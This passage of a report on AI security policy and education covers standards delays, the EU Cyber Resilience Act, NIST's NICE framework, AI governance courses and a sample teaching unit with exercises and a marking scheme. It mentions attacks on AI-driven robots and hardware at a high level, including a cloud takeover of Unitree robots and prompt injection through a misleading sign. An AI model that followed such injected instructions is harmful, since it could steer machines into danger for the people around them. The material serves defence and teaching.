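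Slow drafting is also a fair criticism. Almost 16 months after NIST's concept paper, none of the five overlays is complete. Over the same period, researchers published two attacks that took over Unitree's robots and defeated the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended for its graphics cards. Delay does more harm to detailed advice on defending models than to general principles. New attacks can make the detailed advice outdated before the final version comes out, while least privilege will be good advice whichever model a company uses next year.

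The most serious objection to these rules is that a company can produce complete compliance paperwork for an insecure robot. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of most ordinary products assess their own compliance. The Act requires regular testing, but it does not require an outside team that keeps adapting its attacks. A manufacturer could accurately list encryption, accounts and certificates and still miss a fault like the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud. Regulation 155 is better in this respect because an authority itself tests part of the design, though a sample of tests can miss the same kind of fault.

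The EU's reporting rules are three months old, so nobody can yet measure their effect. Common rules seem likely to remove shared passwords and abandoned products, because inspectors can check for these and the remedies are well known. Documents alone seem much less likely to stop adversarial examples or prompt injection, since published defences against them have often failed. A buyer who needs assurance against these attacks should ask for the report of a recent attack test as well as a declaration of conformity.

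## Teaching AI security policy in AI governance courses

Many of the people who write security rules, or judge whether a supplier has met them, trained in law, policy or management and can make mistakes that an engineer would notice at once. For example, if a policymaker copied RAND's rule of keeping model weights only on servers into a standard for delivery robots, the standard would forbid any robot that can recognise pedestrians while offline. Courses can prevent such mistakes, but those that cover security thoroughly are mostly for engineers, and policymakers tend to get little security teaching in the courses they take.

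### The NICE framework

The NICE framework is NIST's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and the knowledge and skills they require. It describes each piece of knowledge or skill in a short statement, such as "Knowledge of data poisoning cyberattacks", and groups some of these statements into competency areas. NIST added an area for AI security in March 2024, at first with only a title and a description. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (December 2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

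NIST wrote only 38 of the 90 for this purpose, and the other 52 were already in the framework. This fits the evidence from hacked robots, where most of the faults were ordinary.

The description of the area also changed. A NIST poster (2024) presented the planned area as "Cybersecurity of AI systems". The earlier description, published by CISA, covers securing AI against attack, containing it, and reducing the threat from malicious AI or malicious users. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the most benefit with the least risk.

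In Network Intelligence's *Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Jobs*, K. K. Mookhey, who runs a security company, welcomes the new description because under it, security staff would help their organisations use AI instead of only guarding against it. But the description no longer mentions containment, which limits what a misled model can do and is the best defence so far against prompt injection. A course could fit the new wording quite well by teaching employees to write good prompts and check the answers.

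NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* describes the area as a "broad, basic set" of statements and leaves the details of securing AI to the framework's job descriptions, known as work roles. NIST has been slow to add those details. Its *Change Logs* listed a new role for supply chain risk in April 2026, but as of May there was still no role dedicated to securing AI.

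Network Intelligence quotes eight of the new statements from the draft NIST released for comment in June 2025. They cover subjects such as bias, disinformation, poisoned data and mistakes in a model's answers, but none concerns a processor, a sensor or a machine that moves. Eight draft statements are too few to show how the final 90 cover hardware.

The framework covers industrial equipment in a competency area separate from AI security. CISA lists 11 areas, including one for operational technology and one for the digital and physical risks of purchased products. No single area covers a robot whose trained model decides when to brake, so someone training inspectors of delivery robots would have to combine at least these two with AI security.

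The US military's workforce framework links security and policy more clearly. The DoD Cyber Exchange lists knowledge of AI security risks and possible ways to reduce them as core for an "AI Innovation Leader", whose job includes leading policymaking. This is a good precedent for teaching security to people who won't do technical security work, though the one-line requirement doesn't specify how much they should know.

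### From policy courses to engineering courses

BlueDot, a British non-profit, runs some of the best-known courses on AI policy, and its alumni work at organisations such as OpenAI, the European Commission and NATO. Its 2023 reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, has eight weeks of core material, about eleven and a half hours in total, but no week on securing AI systems. The readings on hardware cover AI chips and the monitoring of large training runs. Students therefore learned how governments could use chips to control AI, but not that an attacker might tamper with them.

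By 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* had 12 weeks of about five hours each, with the last four weeks set aside for a project of the student's choice. The course listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and defence among the fields that AI affects. Students could have chosen a project on securing AI systems, but this was not required.

BlueDot's current course, *Frontier AI Governance*, is shorter. It takes about 40 hours over six days or six weeks and is free. Each of its six units has four to five hours of reading and exercises, plus a two-hour discussion. The public description doesn't list the units' topics or a final assessment, so applicants can't tell how much of the course covers security. BlueDot says it is not a course on corporate compliance.

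Professional certificates are for people who already work in privacy, audit or security. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers the AIGP for people who govern AI. ISACA, an association of auditors and security managers, offers the AAISM to people who already hold an established security certificate. Both certificates require a multiple-choice exam.

Total Seminars' course *AI Risk Management for Security Managers* introduces the AAISM and covers its subject matter. It takes about ten hours and has 11 assignments. It begins with steering committees, risk appetite and the choice of a legal framework. Six of its 47 videos are in the two modules on adversarial testing and attack chains. Other modules cover incident plans, emergency shutdown controls and suppliers, so a manager would learn who should act in an attack, but probably not enough to judge an engineer's account of how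 the attack worked.

Graduate School USA, which trains American government staff, sells separate courses on AI security policy and engineering. Its two-day policy course, the *AI Security & Governance for Government Course*, is for federal staff and the organisations that support them. Participants learn to classify AI systems by risk, buy and oversee them, and respond to incidents. They then write a security plan for an agency. The school's *AI Security Foundations Certificate Program* combines this 14-hour course with six hours on attacks and basic defences for security staff who have no background in AI.

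The engineering course, Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems*, has ten modules on topics including poisoned training data, the theft and substitution of models, prompt injection, and how to tell an attack from an ordinary drop in performance. In the final workshop, students write a threat model for an invented system and defend their choice of what to fix first. No module is about hardware or robots.

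| Course | Time | Audience | Security content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fundamentals, 2024 | About 60 hours | Policymakers and researchers | Cybersecurity among several topics | Project of the student's choice |
| BlueDot, current | About 40 hours | People entering AI policy | Not listed | Not listed |
| Total Seminars | About 10 hours | Security managers | Governance, suppliers, incidents, some attacks | 11 assignments |
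| Graduate School USA, fundamentals | 6 hours | Security staff new to AI | Known attacks, agents, basic defences | Not listed |
| Graduate School USA, government | 14 hours | Federal staff and partners | Risk classes, purchasing, oversight, threats | Agency security plan |
| Graduate School USA, engineering | Self-paced | People who secure AI systems | Attacks and defences at every stage of a model's life | Threat model and a defended plan |

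American universities are instead adding governance to technical degrees. *CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, describes two programmes they developed with the National Science Foundation and the National Security Agency. SecureAI teaches students to secure AI systems, and AICyber teaches them to use AI to defend ordinary networks. Both require a unit on AI governance, laws and ethics.

In SecureAI, that is one unit out of 14. Colleges also choose one of two optional units, and students whose college picks the one on selecting and evaluating models can finish without the unit on managing AI risk. A specialist in attacks on models could therefore graduate with little practice in deciding which attacks matter most.

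### Should security be a separate course?

The argument for including a security unit in every governance course is that it reaches the people who make decisions. If 100 people take a governance course each year and ten of them would also take a separate 20-hour security course, a 6.5-hour unit in the governance course would reach all 100 instead of ten.

A short unit may teach students to define terms such as attestation without teaching them to tell whether a supplier's attestation proves anything. It might even do harm. After an hour on prompt injection, a student could mistakenly believe that a filter solves the problem and approve a product that a beginner would have sent to an engineer.

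A separate course can go deeper, but few people may take it. By July 2026, ten institutions had an approved AICyber programme and only three had an approved SecureAI programme, according to NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). SecureAI requires advanced mathematics and deep learning, so it is too technical for most policy students. Kaza and colleagues add that teachers who know both AI and security are scarce, and that poorer colleges may struggle to provide laboratories for testing attacks.

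Detailed technical teaching also goes out of date. Colleges have to show every five years that their programmes still match the official units, whereas NVIDIA's advice on protecting graphics cards from Rowhammer became insufficient within about a year. Colleges can update their teaching sooner, but that timetable doesn't require them to.

Whether a short unit is enough depends on the decisions a student will make. A city official buying robots needs to know that each robot should have its own key and that the city should insist on a test before paying. An official writing a standard for encrypted memory needs to understand how TEE.fail recovered keys from it, or work with an engineer who does. Learning this takes far more than one unit. A short unit is worth having if it teaches the first official what to ask for and the second when to get help. People who draft technical requirements should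 also take the longer course.

A short unit can also be specific if its examples come from the student's own job. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a European training text on law and compliance, describes a data protection officer who works with technical staff to secure systems after a breach and notifies the regulator, so a reader with that job learns how to respond. MinnaLearn's course on trustworthy AI, which is for the general public, compares a model to a guard dog. The comparison helps a beginner see why a model differs from a lock, but it doesn't teach an official what to require.

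Evidence on what students learn would help settle the dispute, but the providers offer very little. Kaza and colleagues report how 16 institutions piloted the programmes, but not how much students learned. Institutions had to submit samples of student work, which can show that a college teaches the material but not what a graduate remembers a year later. The course descriptions from BlueDot, Graduate School USA and Total Seminars include no results from tests given before and after the course.

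Testimonials are weak evidence because providers choose which ones to publish. In one on the 2024 BlueDot course page, Alexandra Souly, who later led the study of poisoned training documents, credits the course with prompting a change of career. A governance course can evidently lead someone into technical security work, but one testimonial doesn't show that other students can recognise a badly secured robot.

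In the 2025 survey by ISC2, an association of security professionals, 41% of respondents named AI as a skill their teams needed, more than named any other skill, and 18% named the security of operational technology. The AI figure doesn't distinguish between securing AI and using it, so it doesn't show how much demand there is for AI security skills.

### A unit of six and a half hours

The following unit is an invented example that would fit BlueDot's format. It takes up about a sixth of a 40-hour course and assumes no technical background. By the end, a student should be able to:

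- trace how an attack reaches a machine and name the check that would have stopped it
- rank several threats and explain what would change the order
- decide during an incident who may stop the machines, and what to find out first
- write a security requirement that an inspector can test.

| When | Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session | A question about an unfamiliar incident | 10 |
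| | Readings | 90 |
| | Ranking threats alone | 50 |
| Live session | Comparing the rankings | 30 |
| | Tabletop incident | 70 |
| | Discussion | 20 |
| Afterwards | Policy memo | 105 |
| | A second question about an unfamiliar incident | 15 |

#### Readings

The 90 minutes of reading begin with a 25-minute account of UniBLEed, the 2026 takeover of Unitree's humanoid robot. It makes a good case study because the missing security checks are publicly documented and students can understand them without knowing how to program.

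The other readings are an excerpt from a free No Starch Press chapter on threat modelling (25 minutes), the pages on the five groups of risk in the six-agency guidance on AI agents (20 minutes), and the opening of the draft profile by Megas and colleagues (20 minutes). The teacher should point out that the profile is a draft and the agencies' guidance is voluntary, because students may assume that any government document is law. Students can look up terms in the glossary of the NIST taxonomy instead of memorising them.

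#### Ranking the threats

The teacher gives students the example of the warehouse company with 200 robots. The cloud account flaw, with its 2% yearly chance, affects an expected 4 robots a year, and the radio takeover affects 0.1. The teacher then adds a third threat, a misleading sign that someone puts up in one aisle, with an invented 30% chance a year. Five robots use the aisle, so the sign affects an expected 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 robots a year and ranks second.

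The arithmetic is easy, so the teacher then changes one fact. The manufacturer now sends commands to ten robots at a time and waits for a supervisor to approve the next ten. If the supervisor notices the attack after the first batch, the cloud flaw affects 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 robots a year, and the sign now ranks first.

Students then work out how wrong the estimate for the sign could be before the order changed again. The sign stays first as long as its yearly chance is above 4%, because 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. A student who can explain this understands that a rough guess is sometimes good enough, and that changing how a system works can matter more than refining an estimate.

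In the live session, students whose rankings differ explain them to each other. Some will object, correctly, that a robot hitting a person matters more than ten robots standing still. The teacher should ask them to keep the calculation and add that harm to it.

#### The tabletop incident

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an incident as it unfolds and decide what they would do. Here a European city uses 40 delivery robots. Students play the city's transport manager, the robots' operator, the manufacturer's head of security and a regulator. After ten minutes of preparation, the teacher gives them a new message every 15 minutes:

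1. Three robots disappear from the network for two minutes and then come back.
2. The manufacturer writes that its robots encrypt all Bluetooth messages.
3. A resident posts a video of a stranger steering one of the robots along a pavement.
4. The manufacturer has corrected its cloud service, but new firmware will take two weeks.

The second message is the most useful for teaching. It is true, and it will reassure students who have learned only that encryption is good. But Unitree's robots also used encryption, so students who followed the case study will ask whether every robot has its own key and who can obtain it.

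After the third message, students have to decide who has the authority to stop the robots. The operator can stop all 40, but some may be in the middle of a road, and the transport manager may not know whether the contract allows the city to order a stop. The manufacturer also has to decide whether it is now certain enough that an attack has happened for the EU's 24-hour reporting deadline to start.

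The fourth message has no single right answer. The city could keep all the robots parked for two weeks, or run them only with an employee walking beside each one. The teacher should judge students by their reasons and by whether they asked if anyone had tested the cloud repair.

#### The policy memo

Each student then writes a memo of about 600 words advising the head of a city council whether to buy 50 new delivery robots, and on what conditions. It has to include one recommendation, two security requirements with a test for each, the main cost, and one important fact that the council doesn't yet know. Each row of this marking scheme is worth five points:

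| What the marker looks for | Answer that earns one point | Answer that earns five |
|---|---|---|
| A route from attacker to harm | "Robots are vulnerable to prompt injection." | "A false sign could direct a robot into the road, because its model treats signs as instructions." |
| A requirement someone can test | "The supplier must use strong encryption." | "Before we pay, we will register two robots to two accounts. Neither account may control the other's robot." |
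| A cost | "We must balance security and innovation." | "Pairing each robot by hand takes three minutes, so 50 will take two and a half hours." |
| An unknown that affects the decision | "Threats are constantly evolving." | "The supplier hasn't shown that its repair works on the current firmware. We should see a test result before signing." |

If marking a memo takes 12 minutes and the marker earns £40 an hour, each memo costs £8 to mark. BlueDot estimated in 2024 that its longer course cost about £600 per participant, so marking one memo per participant would add just over 1% to a similar budget. Finding markers who can tell a good requirement from one that only sounds plausible is harder than paying them, and a provider with thousands of candidates has a reason to prefer multiple-choice exams.

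#### What the unit leaves out

The unit leaves out programming and the mathematics of adversarial examples because policy students won't design defences against altered images. It is more useful for them to learn that defences often fail against attackers who adapt, which a teacher can explain in two sentences. The unit omits Rowhammer and encrypted memory for a similar reason. Teachers should tell students plainly that an official who has to write rules about either should consult an engineer.

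The unit also leaves out most of the law, because lists of articles and dates take a long time to learn and soon change. A student who knows what a good security test looks like can look up which law requires one.

Leaving out the theft of model weights is harder to justify in a course on frontier AI. Many of its students will work on policy for the largest AI companies, where a stolen model could matter far more than a hijacked delivery robot. The teacher could keep the four activities and replace the robots with an AI company that suspects an employee of copying its weights. The robots do have an advantage for beginners, because their flaws and repairs are public, while companies rarely publish details of how they protect their weights.

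### Detecting students who learned only the vocabulary

A glossary quiz can't show whether a student understands security, and multiple choice flatters the results. If every question has four options and students who don't know an answer guess at random, a class that knows a share k of the answers will score:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A class that scores 70% therefore knows only 60% of the answers, and knowing a definition is a low standard to begin with.

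A better test describes an unfamiliar machine without technical terms. For example, a hotel's cleaning robots obey anybody who opens the hotel's app and enters a robot's number. The hotel proposes to require longer passwords, and students have to say whether that would help. It would not, because an attacker can log in to their own account with a long password and then enter the number of somebody else's robot. The app needs to check who may control which robot. A student who has memorised "strong authentication" is likely to approve the hotel's plan.

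A second question might describe a farm drone that lands wherever a painted sign marks a safe place, and a seller who offers to encrypt the drone's video. Encryption wouldn't stop the drone from landing at a false sign either, since the camera reads the sign correctly. The drone needs another way to check that the ground is safe.

Half the class should answer the hotel question before the unit and the drone question afterwards, and the other half should do the reverse. Otherwise, an apparent improvement might only mean the second question was easier. The teacher can also ask students how confident they are in their answers. If confidence rises but the share of correct answers doesn't, the unit has probably made students more likely to make dangerous decisions.

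If scores on a glossary quiz rise from 40% to 95%, but correct answers to the unfamiliar question rise only from 25% to 30%, the class has learned vocabulary but barely improved at applying it. The next class should spend less time on the readings and more on the second message of the tabletop exercise, where a true statement about encryption distracts from the missing check.

A single class is too small to give a precise result. If 14 out of 20 students answer correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among similar students is about 46% to 88%. With 140 correct answers from 200 students, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. A provider that runs many groups could collect that many answers fairly quickly.

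Such a provider could also run a randomized comparison without denying anyone the unit. It could choose half its groups at random to take the unit in the second week, ask everyone the same unfamiliar question at the end of the fourth, and give the unit to the remaining groups in the fifth. To compare the unit with a separate technical course, it could offer places on that course by lottery and, six months later, ask everyone who entered to review the same made-up supplier bid, which would list several impressive-sounding protections but lack one necessary check. Counting how many people in each group noticed the missing check would give much better evidence than either side has now.
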